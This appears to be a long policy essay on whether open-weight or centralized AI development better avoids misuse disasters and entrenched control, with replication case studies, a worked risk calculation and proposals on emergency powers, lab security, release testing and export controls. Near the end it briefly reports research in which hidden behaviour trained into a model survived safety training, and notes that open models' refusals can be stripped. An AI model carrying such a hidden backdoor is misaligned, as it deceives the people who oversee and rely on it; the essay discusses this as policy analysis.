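Anthropic's customers lost access to two models overnight in June 2026. This could show whether losing access to a closed model drives people to open alternatives, but there is little public evidence. Moonshot had to stop accepting new users days after K3's launch because it ran out of computing capacity. But K3 also cost several times less than its American rivals and had just done well in tests, so it would probably have attracted many users without the shutdown.

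Most of those new users were also renting K3 from Moonshot, so they had exchanged one provider that could cut them off for another. Running K3 independently is expensive. Even with each parameter compressed to half a byte, the weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a personal computer's memory can hold. Companies and governments with large servers can run an open model of this size themselves, but ordinary users have to go through them to use it.

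The shutdown can't have caused Moonshot to build K3, because it came five weeks before K3's unveiling and a model that large takes months to plan and train. Any developer who started an open model because of the order might not have finished it by the end of 2026.

The order probably had more effect on politics. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) read the July letter as an attempt to stop the government from restricting open weights on safety grounds, and thought this worry was reasonable after what had happened to Fable 5. But the letter doesn't mention the order, and talk of restricting Chinese models was a more immediate reason to write it.

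### Whether closure caused the copies

Keeping a model closed caused an open replication only if the replication's developers would not have built a similar open model had the original been open. Their stated motives are useful evidence, but developers might also say they want to open up AI because it sounds good.

| Closed model | Open counterpart | Delay | How close it came | Declared reaction to closure |
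|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | 6 months | Same size, similar scores | Yes |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | GPT-NeoX, February 2022 | 21 months | A ninth of the size | Yes |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT, May 2022 | 24 months | Roughly equal, with the largest version on request only | Yes |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | BLOOM, July 2022 | 26 months | Same size, behind the improved GPT-3 | In part |
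| o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months | Close, but behind on at least one test | No |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 3 months | Ahead on several tests | None reported |

EleutherAI is the clearest case of a group reacting to a closed model. Its founders came together to replace a model they couldn't download, and many had no other reason to train language models. The Brown students' replication is nearly as clear a case, but it changed little because OpenAI published the original model three months later. Meta had its own research programme and would probably have trained large models anyway, but the closure of other models seems to have influenced its decision to share its own.

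The makers of R1 and K3 had commercial reasons to build strong models regardless of what OpenAI and Anthropic did. Chinese companies also can't rely on American services. Anthropic bars them from using its models, and the US government restricts the chips they need. Such exclusion gives a country a reason to develop its own models, but China's government wanted a strong AI industry long before any American company refused to serve Chinese customers.

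Developers have also published models when there was no closed model to react to. Google released the weights of BERT, an influential language model, in 2018, before OpenAI withheld GPT-2. Researchers wanted others to use and cite their work, and companies wanted outside programmers to adopt their tools.

Falling costs would have led people to copy closed models even without a grievance. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a copy of the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). In July 2024 he trained a copy about the size of the largest GPT-2 for $672, roughly a seventy-fifth of what the Brown students had estimated five years earlier.

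Closed developers also made copying easier by publishing their methods. EleutherAI lacked the resources to test many training settings for GPT-NeoX, so it took most of them from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. Meta also based OPT's design on that paper. OpenAI did not publish its training method for o1, but DeepSeek found a working one within months. The release of o1 may have helped by showing competitors that long reasoning was worth pursuing.

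Even where keeping a model closed clearly provoked a copy, the capability did not spread faster than it would have if the model had been published. If OpenAI had released GPT-3's weights in May 2020, anyone could have had them more than two years before BLOOM. Closure could still speed up the spread of later models, because people who organise to replace one closed model leave behind data, software and experience that make the next copy easier to build. EleutherAI assembled the Pile, a large public training dataset, for its own copies, and Meta later used parts of it for OPT.

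A secret national project that published no papers and sold no access would be harder to copy than GPT-3, because outsiders couldn't borrow its training settings or train their own models on its answers. But more people would want to copy it. EleutherAI formed when OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3, and a project that served only its own government would leave far more customers, and other governments, without access. Those governments could fund much larger efforts than volunteers could, as Britain funded its own atomic bomb after the United States ended their partnership in 1946.

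## Whether the two dangers can be weighed as separate alternatives

People who compare openness with centralization usually estimate how likely each policy is to lead to a misuse catastrophe or to entrenched control, and then add up the risks. This works only if the estimates include the cases where one danger causes the other. If disasters often lead to entrenched control, openness is riskier than it looks, and if concentrated projects often leak, so is centralization. Nobody has measured the real probabilities, but in the invented example below, the link from disaster to control makes the gap in risk between the two policies five times as wide, while a high enough chance of a leak reverses which policy is riskier.

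### The argument against weighing them separately

The argument has five premises:

1. The usual comparison counts only disaster against openness and only control against centralization.
2. A disaster makes entrenched control more likely.
3. Concentrated AI often gets out anyway, which makes a disaster more likely than the usual comparison assumes.
4. Openness therefore carries an extra risk of control, and centralization an extra risk of disaster.
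5. These extra risks are large enough, and different enough in size, to change which policy is better.

The last premise is the hardest to support, because linked dangers could keep the same ranking if the extra risks were small or roughly equal.

The claim that the two dangers are usually weighed as separate alternatives describes public debate fairly well. Dario Amodei's July 2026 post for Anthropic, for example, lists two "nightmare scenarios". His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. His secondary worry is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He connects the two only through a shared remedy. Keeping advanced chips from China would hinder both the authoritarian government and the training of models beyond the reach of American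 law.

Amodei had drawn a closer connection between the two dangers in January, when he warned in *The Adolescence of Technology* that an overreaction to AI-enabled terrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state. More careful comparisons also avoid weighing the dangers as separate alternatives. Hadshar and Davidson, for instance, considered theft, racing and the concentration of power together before judging a single Western project.

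### From disaster to control

In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that fear of catastrophe could lead to tyranny. He observes that communist rule in the Soviet Union and China was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people. It softened or collapsed under successors who were less willing to inflict such suffering, partly because officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. If a totalitarian government ruled the whole world, there would be no freer countries to compare it with, so its leaders might never lose faith in it. Caplan therefore thinks world government is the most dangerous political development, and he fears that "overblown doomsday worries" could persuade people to create one.

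On this account, frightening predictions might be enough to bring about the control that Caplan fears, even without a disaster. That would make the first path shorter. A campaign to restrict open models could also contribute to that control if it exaggerated the danger.

Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He lowered the figure to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raised it to 25% if it falls to one. He admits these are guesses, and he wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the scenario. His reasoning suggests that entrenched control in a single country would be less stable while freer countries existed for comparison.

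In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom also expects disasters to lead to control, but he is less sure that this would be a mistake. If a technology let a few people devastate civilization, he thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use it whatever the punishment, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Governments might have to watch everyone all the time to stop them. He calculates that this would take less than 1% of the world's economic output if it cost $140 per person a year. He expects that after attackers had destroyed a few great cities, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

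Bostrom accepts that a harmful ideology or interest group could capture a world government and never allow an alternative. He does not say whether the protection such a government would provide is worth that risk. In a discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a reader defending Bostrom says he would agree that totalitarianism and surveillance pose enormous risks. Caplan accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were really doomed without drastic action, but he thinks most problems that people once called intolerable were not. Bostrom and Caplan disagree mainly about how real the threats are, and both expect fear to lead to sweeping control.

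Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, suggests a route to control that doesn't need emergency powers. Disinformation, unemployment and AI-enabled attacks could weaken governments, which could then fall to authoritarian coups. The new rulers could use AI to become much stronger than the governments they replaced. If Bales is right, a country could strictly limit emergency powers and still end up under entrenched control after a series of AI disasters.

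### From concentration to spread

Defenders of open models often argue that closing them would not contain dangerous AI. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2024 that America's adversaries are good at espionage and that stealing a model is relatively easy. He expected a world of closed models to leave a few big companies and hostile governments with the best AI, while start-ups and universities missed out. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing would probably be ineffective or counterproductive, and that if AI turned out to be catastrophically powerful, licensing could create an imbalance of power severe enough to destroy society. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer to make society more resilient to misuse, partly because limiting AI to a few actors creates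 single points of failure.

None of these arguments quite supports the second path. Zuckerberg's scenario ends with the weights in the hands of a foreign state, which would have good reason to keep them secret. Howard mainly fears concentrated power itself, so his objection to centralization holds even if nothing leaks. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about single points of failure covers many kinds of breakdown besides theft.

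Bostrom describes a leak that does reach everyone. He imagines that a nuclear bomb had turned out to need only glass, metal and a battery, and that the US government had responded by banning physics research outside its own secure facilities. Physicists who lost their jobs would work out the reason for the ban, and some would tell colleagues. Careless or disgruntled government employees would let the secret slip, spies would carry it abroad, and foreign scientists would discover it independently. But this secret is an idea that a person can explain in a minute. A method for training AI models could spread this way, whereas a thief who wanted a model's weights would have to copy terabytes of data.

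A concentrated project might also provoke attacks that don't spread the technology. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for dominance in AI, using anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also want states to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking chips and protecting weights. In their scheme, several states have powerful AI, none has a monopoly, and terrorists have no access. The usual choice between openness and centralization leaves out this arrangement, which is neither open nor fully centralized. Barnett and Scher's Threat of Sabotage scenario is similar.

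Caplan sees leaks as a protection against world domination. Bostrom had suggested in a 2006 paper that a nation or bloc might use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan replied in a footnote that, with modern communications, the first mover could hardly keep the breakthrough to itself long enough to do this. A leak could therefore make world domination less likely but a disaster more likely.

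### A worked example

Suppose that a misuse catastrophe and entrenched control would be equally bad, and that we use invented probabilities for some fixed period, such as the next few decades. Under openness, the chance of a disaster is 10% and the chance of control is 2%. Under centralization, the chances are 1% and 10%, respectively. If we simply add them, openness scores 12% and centralization 11%, so centralization is slightly better.

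Now suppose a disaster raises the chance of control to 50% under either policy. The figures of 2% and 10% then apply only if no disaster happens. Under openness, a disaster has a 10% chance of happening and leads to control half the time. Without a disaster, control still happens 2% of the time. The overall chance of control is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.068, or 6.8%. Adding the 10% chance of disaster gives 16.8%.

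The same calculation for centralization gives a 10.4% chance of control and a total of 11.4%. The gap between the policies grows from 1 point to 5.4 points, in favour of centralization. This link hurts openness more because more disasters occur under openness.

Technology may also leak from a centralized project. Suppose a leak raises the chance of disaster under centralization to 10%, the same as under openness, while the chance of control without a disaster stays at 10%. Centralization with a leak is then worse than openness, because disaster is just as likely and control is more likely.

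| | Openness | Centralization without a leak | Centralization after a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Chance of control if there is a disaster | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of control if there isn't | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Overall chance of control | 6.8% | 10.4% | 14% |
| Total | 16.8% | 11.4% | 24% |

Each percentage point in the chance of a leak therefore adds 0.126 points to centralization's total, which is one hundredth of the difference between 24 and 11.4. Centralization leads by 5.4 points when the chance of a leak is zero, so it remains the better policy as long as that chance is below about 43% (5.4 ÷ 12.6 ≈ 0.43).

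That figure covers the whole period. A project with a 10% risk of theft each year would have a 41% chance of at least one theft within five years and 47% within six, so it would lose its advantage in the sixth year if every theft had the full effect.

The totals measure expected harm, not the chance that something goes wrong, because a disaster and entrenched control can both happen and the total counts that case twice. Bales says that harms interact when they do much more damage together than separately. In the example, the link from disaster to control adds 4.8 points to openness's total of 12.

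### Changing the assumptions

The break-even point of 43% depends heavily on the invented numbers. The table below changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Openness | Centralization without a leak | Centralization after a leak | Centralization is better if the chance of a leak is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | 11.4% | 24% | Below 43% |
| A disaster leads to control 20% of the time | 13.8% | 11.1% | 21% | Below 27% |
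| A second catastrophe adds no harm after the first | 11.8% | 10.9% | 19% | Below 11% |
| Control is twice as bad as disaster | 23.6% | 21.8% | 38% | Below 11% |
| A leak raises the chance of disaster only to 4% | 16.8% | 11.4% | 15.6% | Anything |
| A leak also cuts the chance of control without a disaster to 2% | 16.8% | 11.4% | 16.8% | Anything below 100% |

The more often disasters lead to control, the more it is worth giving up to prevent them, and the more leaks centralization can have and still be worthwhile. This no longer holds if a second catastrophe adds nothing to the harm of the first, for instance because the disaster was so bad that a dictatorship afterwards made little difference. That seems doubtful for a disaster that most people survive, since they would then have to live under the control.

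The case where control is twice as bad matters most for people who fear tyranny above all. Without the links, openness would score 14% and centralization 21%, so they would prefer openness. With the link from disaster to control, openness scores 23.6%, which is worse than the 21% for a centralized project that never leaks. These people could therefore have reason to restrict open models. But this reversal is fragile, because an 11% chance of a leak would restore the preference for openness.

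The damage a leak would do matters at least as much as its likelihood. With the original numbers, centralization is better whenever its overall chance of disaster, including from leaks, is below about 4.9%. If a foreign government stole the weights and kept them to itself, as the Soviet Union did with the plans for the atomic bomb, the chance of disaster might well stay below that, and centralization would be better even if a leak were certain. If a leak would be more like the Shadow Brokers case, the original assumption of 10% is reasonable.

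The result in this example also depends on whether leaks break monopolies, as Caplan argues. If a leak cuts the chance of control without a disaster to 2%, the leaked project becomes just like openness, so centralization would at worst be as bad as openness. The second path counts against centralization only if a leak spreads the danger while leaving the project's power largely intact. That is plausible, since a government whose weights leaked would still have its chips, its police and its newer models.

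### Whether the two paths form a loop

If a government took lasting control of AI after a disaster, its project could leak, and the leak could lead to another disaster. This cycle sustains itself if each disaster causes one or more further disasters on average, and dies out quickly if the average is well below one.

In the worked example, a disaster leads to control half the time. If the controlling project has a 43% chance of leaking, and a leak raises the chance of disaster by nine percentage points, each disaster causes an average of about 0.02 further disasters (0.50 × 0.43 × 0.09), or one for every 50. Even if control and the leak were both certain, the average would be only 0.09. For the cycle to sustain itself at the original chances of control and leaking, each leak would have to cause four to five disasters on average.

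That could happen only if the leaked model stayed dangerous for a very long time. Nobody can recall leaked weights, so they could enable more than one attack, but defences would probably improve after each one. Bales is most concerned about loops that weaken slowly or not at all with each turn, while this one shrinks to about a fiftieth of its strength each time.

Entrenched control is also unlikely to happen twice, because it is hard to undo. A second disaster could make the control harsher, but most of the damage would be done the first time. Temporary controls could recur, and if some powers stayed in place after each emergency, as the ratchet thesis predicts, a series of small disasters could entrench control even if no single one would have.

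The calculation slightly underestimates the risk after the first disaster. If a government took control because of an open model, the copies already in circulation would remain, and someone could use the same weights in another attack without a leak. The chance of another disaster therefore wouldn't immediately fall to the 1% assumed for centralization.

Ćirković, Bostrom's co-editor on the 2008 book, replied to him in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, which describes a different "vicious circle" that doesn't need a leak. In his account, stronger surveillance and policing create a creeping totalitarianism, which radicalises more people. Some of them become willing to destroy civilization, which makes the world more vulnerable and gives governments a reason to tighten surveillance again.

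Ćirković's main illustration comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which Ye Wenjie sees Red Guards beat her father to death, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade Earth. The story vividly shows how repression could drive someone to seek catastrophe, but it is little evidence of how often this happens. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that countries under a state of emergency suffer more terrorism, but this is weak evidence that repression has this effect, because terrorism may instead lead governments to declare emergencies.

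Surveillance would have to create attackers faster than it stops them for the cycle to sustain itself. If it stopped 90% of plots, the number of plotters would have to grow more than tenfold before more plots succeeded than before. If it stopped half, the number would have to more than double. Crude surveillance that harasses many people and catches few attackers is therefore the most likely to make matters worse. Caplan's history suggests that thorough repression is usually stable, since the later Soviet Union kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, but those dissidents could not download an AI model to help them attack anyone.

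### Objections to the argument from linkage

The links may be much weaker than the example assumes. If each of the three premises that follow the disaster on the first path had an even chance of being true, a disaster would lead to control one time in eight. Centralization would then be better only if the chance of a leak were below about 22%, and without a leak it would be better by about two points.

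Disasters may also be less likely than people fear. In a blog post on Bostrom's paper, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is steadily letting smaller groups do more damage. He has yet to see a data series that shows such a trend for guns, bombs, germs, hacking or similar harms. He also warns against basing policy on very unlikely, extreme cases. His doubt is a fair challenge to general claims about technology, but it doesn't settle the case of AI, where much of the evidence comes from tests of models newer than his post.

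Links can also offset each other. In the worked example, a leak chance of about 35% puts centralization one point ahead, as it was before we counted any links. Someone who ignored the links would then have reached the right answer by coincidence. Other links reduce harm. Bales notes that dramatic AI accidents might encourage careful regulation, which could prevent other harms, though he deliberately focuses on how things could go badly. His paper therefore shows that linked dangers are plausible, but not that the links make matters worse on balance.

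Each side tends to cite the link that helps its case. The signatories of the July letter that Microsoft published cited the dangers of concentration to argue for open weights, but a disaster traced to an open model could also produce concentration. Supporters of restrictions warn that a disaster would bring tyranny, but a restricted project could also leak. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, objects that Anthropic's argument about China concerns capability in the wrong state's hands, which may justify American policy but "is not a safety argument". It adds that the Hugging Face incident, which involved no open weights, counts against relying on closed laboratories. Both sides have commercial interests, but that does not make the links they cite false.

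The same link can also support opposite policies, so it can't show by itself which policy is best. If disasters lead to tyranny, one response is to restrict models to prevent disasters, and another is to limit what governments may do after a disaster. Caplan concludes instead that people should be much more sceptical of predicted disasters.

It also doesn't show that the two dangers are impossible to weigh. People can still compare two totals if each covers every route to the harm. The links become a problem only when someone leaves some routes out of a risk estimate or counts a link twice.

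A simple check can reveal both mistakes. Suppose someone says that openness has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 2% chance of ending in entrenched control by any route. They can't also believe that half of such disasters lead to control, because that route alone would have a 5% chance. For their estimates to be consistent, at most one disaster in five can lead to control. Anyone who gives separate probabilities for the two dangers should therefore also estimate how often a disaster would lead to control and how often a leak would lead to a disaster. Those estimates depend partly on rules that choosing openness or centralization doesn't settle, such as when emergency powers expire and who may hold copies of the weights.

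## Rules that would cut one path without feeding the other

Limits on emergency powers would weaken the first path without doing much to strengthen the second, and measures that reduce the harm of an attack would weaken both. Rules on laboratory security and model release are harder to judge, because they give power over the industry to whoever decides which companies are secure enough and which models are too dangerous. Nobody has tried most of these proposals on AI, so much of the evidence comes from other fields.

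### Limits on emergency powers

In October 2026 the Cato Institute proposed four limits on the emergency powers that state governors might use in an AI crisis:

1. A governor would need objective, verifiable findings to declare an emergency, for example from a technical body independent of the company whose system caused the incident. Public anxiety or a laboratory's own warning would not be enough.
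2. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature ratified it within a short period, such as 14 days.
3. It would expire after a fixed time, and each renewal would need a fresh vote and fresh evidence.
4. Legislators would list in advance the powers available for AI incidents and leave out the most sweeping ones, such as commandeering property or suspending unrelated laws.

Cato wants legislators to act before a crisis because fear is already shaping policy. It cites a poll in which 17% of Americans thought advanced AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, and another 46% thought this significantly or moderately likely.

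Cato cites the Model State Emergency Health Powers Act, which it calls the Model State Emergency Powers Act, as an example of a check on declarations. Legal scholars at Georgetown and Johns Hopkins drafted the act in late 2001, after the anthrax letters, and most states have adopted at least some of its provisions. It tells a governor to consult the state's public health authority before declaring an emergency. This is a weak model for an objective trigger, because the governor doesn't need the authority's agreement and can skip the consultation when time is short. A declaration lapses after 30 days, but the governor can renew it alone. Civil liberties groups criticised the act in 2001 for giving officials too much power over people and property.

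Limits on emergency powers have held best where an emergency ends unless legislators vote to continue it. Pennsylvania's emergency ended within a month after voters removed the governor's power to veto its termination, and two surveillance powers that Congress gave expiry dates after 2001 eventually lapsed. Presidents, by contrast, can renew a national emergency with a signature, and bills that would end federal emergencies unless Congress voted to continue them have repeatedly failed.

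Officials can also avoid the limits by using a different law, as Michigan's health department did in 2020. The June order against Anthropic rested on export law and required no declaration, so Cato's reforms would not have affected it even if they had applied to the federal government. To close this gap, legislators would have to attach the vote and the expiry date to the action itself, such as shutting down a model, whatever law officials used.

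Cato argues that a governor could still respond in the first hours of an emergency. That is true of the ratification rule, which matters only after the governor has acted. If a 14-day rule had covered the June order, the deadline would have fallen on June 26, the day the Commerce Department relaxed its restrictions on Mythos 5. Congress would have had to vote while the negotiations were still going on, which seems a reasonable requirement for switching off a product worldwide.

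The objective trigger could cause more serious delays, since investigators may need weeks to establish whether AI played a part. Legislators could let a governor act on reasonable suspicion and require the independent finding at the first renewal. Faster reporting would also help. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* by Fist, Khan and colleagues.

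Some legislatures rarely meet. In Texas, regular sessions last 140 days every two years, and only the governor can call a special one. A 14-day rule there would end a justified emergency by default unless members could reconvene themselves or vote remotely. Cato's reforms, which no AI emergency has tested, would not make theft or copying more likely, so their main risk is a slower or shorter response to a real attack.

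### Government help for several laboratories

Hadshar and Davidson's tentative preference for several AI projects over one depends partly on whether the government can help several companies protect themselves. Many national security writers think it should. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that security at the leading laboratories is a national security responsibility that Washington can't leave to private business decisions. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* makes a similar case for models that companies have trained but not released. RAND notes that some companies have made voluntary security commitments but face competitive pressures.

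A presidential memorandum in early June 2026 had already directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to build partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced models. These partnerships may include vetting staff, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, which proposes matching the checks to what each employee can access. Most employees would need only checks of immigration status and government watch lists. Investigators would look into the foreign contacts of people who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities. The few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would face the strictest scrutiny, including continuous vetting.

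Vetting could drive researchers away. As of July 2023, roughly 70% of the leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Administration officials suggested barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea after companies objected. A ban would remove some possible spies, but it would also send people who know American training methods to competitors, which would feed the second path.

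California law also requires an employer who hires an outside investigator to give the employee written notice and the right to request a copy of the report, which could reveal a counterintelligence inquiry. The article suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the laboratory only a recommendation. But then neither the laboratory nor the employee could check the evidence, and officials could use the system to remove someone for political reasons.

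Companies could also protect one another without merging. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that doubts about competition law keep American developers from working together to stop Chinese companies from distilling their models. Three of the developers did start sharing information about distillation in April. The article proposes a targeted legal fix, which would cost the government almost nothing. A broad exemption, however, might let the largest companies go beyond blocking fake accounts and agree on prices or shut out newcomers.

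The main alternative is a single project that several governments control. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes that nine founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, ban large training runs outside the project. The United States would have 52% of the votes, but major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders. Other countries that stayed out of the race would receive a share of the profits, which would give them less reason to steal the models or build their own.

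The project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders so that the pieces are useless unless someone has enough of them. If any five of the nine pieces could unlock the weights, and a thief had an independent 20% chance of stealing each piece, the chance of stealing at least five would be about 2%. But the project has to put the weights back together to run the model, so a thief could attack a data centre instead. The proposal's writer tentatively favours such a project over the alternatives but has become more hesitant about it. One of the writer's main worries is the concentration of power.

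### When protection becomes control

Leicht's *Locked Down* describes how government help could turn into control without anyone intending it. Officials ask for a say in decisions that affect security. Companies agree, partly because they share the concern and partly because they fear what the government might do if they refused. Officials often withdraw part of each measure, but something usually remains. Leicht thinks the result could be stable, because the government could use the best AI to monitor chips and watch for anyone catching up.

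A government can invest in a company without taking control of it. Observer's *Nvidia’s Governance Gaps Show Why Critical Tech Companies Need a National Security* (2026) reports that the US government's 9.9% stake in Intel came with no board seat or right to information, and that the government agreed to vote with the board. The article criticises this arrangement as too passive and calls for oversight inside each company. But even without votes, a government can influence a company that depends on it for contracts, licences and protection from spies.

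The risk seems greatest when the officials who protect a company can also punish it. If an intelligence agency vets a laboratory's staff and guards its networks, the laboratory will find it hard to refuse the agency's requests about who may use its models. OpenAI accepted such a request over GPT-5.6 without a legal order. Such requests are harder to detect because the administration's review framework is secret. *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, an article posted by the AI Now Institute, reports that only participating companies can see the framework's details.

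A published security standard would be safer. Companies could choose how to meet it, independent auditors could check compliance, and companies that failed could appeal. The agency that gave advice would not decide penalties. Leicht similarly wants to divide power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between the government and outside bodies.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing independent examiners inside AI companies, as regulators do at large banks and nuclear plants. The examiners would notice careless practices long before a breach made them public. A government could also use their access to learn a company's secrets or pressure its managers, so it would matter whom they reported to.

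Congress could write such rules into law after the new members take office in January 2027. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks both parties would support making companies protect their weights before they train more powerful models. But overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, and he counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives. A security rule that can stop a company from training could also be used to stop it for other reasons, so the criteria for stopping a company and the process for appealing matter as much as the security requirements.

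### Release rules based on tests

A government could let developers publish any model that tests show to be safe enough, instead of banning open-weight models. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* suggests that federal agencies publish a common hazard scale for AI within six months. The scale would be modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the safety levels for biological laboratories. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and more dangerous models would need stronger safeguards.

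This approach fits closed models better than open ones. Leicht points out that the filters that satisfied the government about Fable 5 would never work for an open model, because users can remove them. If a model has a dangerous ability, the only reliable safeguard is to keep its weights private. Testers would therefore have to remove an open model's refusals and give it extra training before measuring what it can do. They would also have to leave a margin for improvements users might make later.

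An American rule would leave Chinese models untouched, and might push users towards them if it stopped American companies from publishing competitive models. Courts might also strike it down. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

If officials alone decided what was dangerous, release rules would also strengthen the first path, because officials could block a competitor's model even without a disaster. Published thresholds and outside testers would reduce that risk but not remove it, since setting any threshold requires a judgement about how much danger is acceptable.

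A government also needs ways to respond to a bad test result. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, cites the 18-day shutdown in June as a reason to create intermediate steps. For a closed model, these could include blocking one dangerous function, checking new customers more closely, or delaying access for a few weeks.

### Giving defenders access first

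Since April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have given selected defenders access to some of their best models for finding software flaws. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos found more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws across about 50 partners in the restricted programme. Mozilla used it to fix 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier version of Claude had found. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

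These results are the strongest direct evidence for any proposal to limit the spread of AI, though much of that evidence seems to come from the participants. They show that early access helps defenders find flaws, but someone still has to install the fixes, and most of WannaCry's victims had not done so.

If downloadable models trail closed ones by about four months, defenders who get a closed model a month before its release have about five months to make repairs. That would be enough for a browser that updates itself, but perhaps not for a hospital scanner whose manufacturer has to approve every change. Attackers who stole an account or got around the safeguards would shorten that time.

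Early access concentrates power in the organizations that receive it. Smaller companies and foreign hospitals need protection too, and a permanent head start would give the chosen companies a commercial advantage. Publishing the criteria for joining and setting a fixed end date for early access would keep that advantage small. The early-access period also has to be short enough that developers still cooperate.

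### Export controls at points still within reach

Khawam argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open-weight models only if they target the right chokepoints. The obvious ones come before a model is published: the chips that developers train on, the data centres they rent, and the closed models they distil. Controls at these points don't require the government to search private computers.

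Enforcement still depends on the companies that sell the technology. Observer reports that in May 2026 Nvidia had no chief compliance officer, and that the chief executive's own team reviewed compliance risk. Megaspeed, the data-centre company under criminal investigation, had bought billions of dollars of Nvidia hardware. Chip controls are therefore likely to slow Chinese developers rather than stop them, and they give China a stronger reason to make its own chips.

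An article in Just Security recommends gradually escalating measures against Chinese companies that distil American models. The government could put them on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to a company, and add financial sanctions under a new executive order. Presidents can use the relevant sanctions law only in a declared national emergency, so using the sanctions against the second path would add to the emergency powers that have proved hardest to end. Congress could avoid this by passing an ordinary sanctions law for distillation, with an expiry date.

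Sanctions also need proof. The public evidence that Moonshot trained its models on Claude's answers is still disputed, and a government that punished a company on secret evidence would have the same discretion it used against Anthropic in June.

### The proposed disclosure rule for Chinese models

In November 2026 Reuters reported that the Trump administration was considering requiring American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI models. Officials at the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the plan, according to the report, which Hindustan Times published as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. It wasn't clear whether the idea was gaining support or would lead to a formal rule.

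The aim is to discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning them. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. It told Reuters that it relies overwhelmingly on American models and runs the few Chinese ones it uses through American providers. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, welcomed the idea and said risks remain even when companies run the models on their own infrastructure. China's embassy objected to politicising trade and technology.

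Several technology investors attacked the plan on the *All-In* podcast, according to an account that Freedom Bunker (2026) republished. David Friedberg argued that restricting or labelling open-source software creates a regulated monopoly for closed products, and called it a path to tyranny. Chamath Palihapitiya thought a notice on a website would do nothing, because companies would rather post it than give up cheaper models. The host, Jason Calacanis, said there were no back doors in the models and that people would soon find any that existed. He was too confident, because Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that hidden behaviour they had trained into a model survived standard safety training.

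Palihapitiya is probably closest to the truth. Chinese models were the three most used on the marketplace OpenRouter in October, and even a US government website had used one from Alibaba. A notice might embarrass a few well-known companies, but criminals would not post one. The notice would also label a model by its country of origin, but an American open model with its refusals removed could be just as dangerous.

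The rule would therefore do little to weaken the first path. Friedberg's fear of tyranny seems excessive for a line on a website, but the rule could slightly increase concentration if customers moved to closed American services. It might reduce concentration if they moved instead to American open models, such as those from Meta and Nvidia.

### Resilience

Some measures reduce the damage from an attack no matter who has the models. Fist, Khan and colleagues list resilience among seven areas where they think the US could act now without much regret. They would accept only measures that are cheap or useful even if the worst risks never appear, and that don't create a regulatory system someone is likely to misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies.

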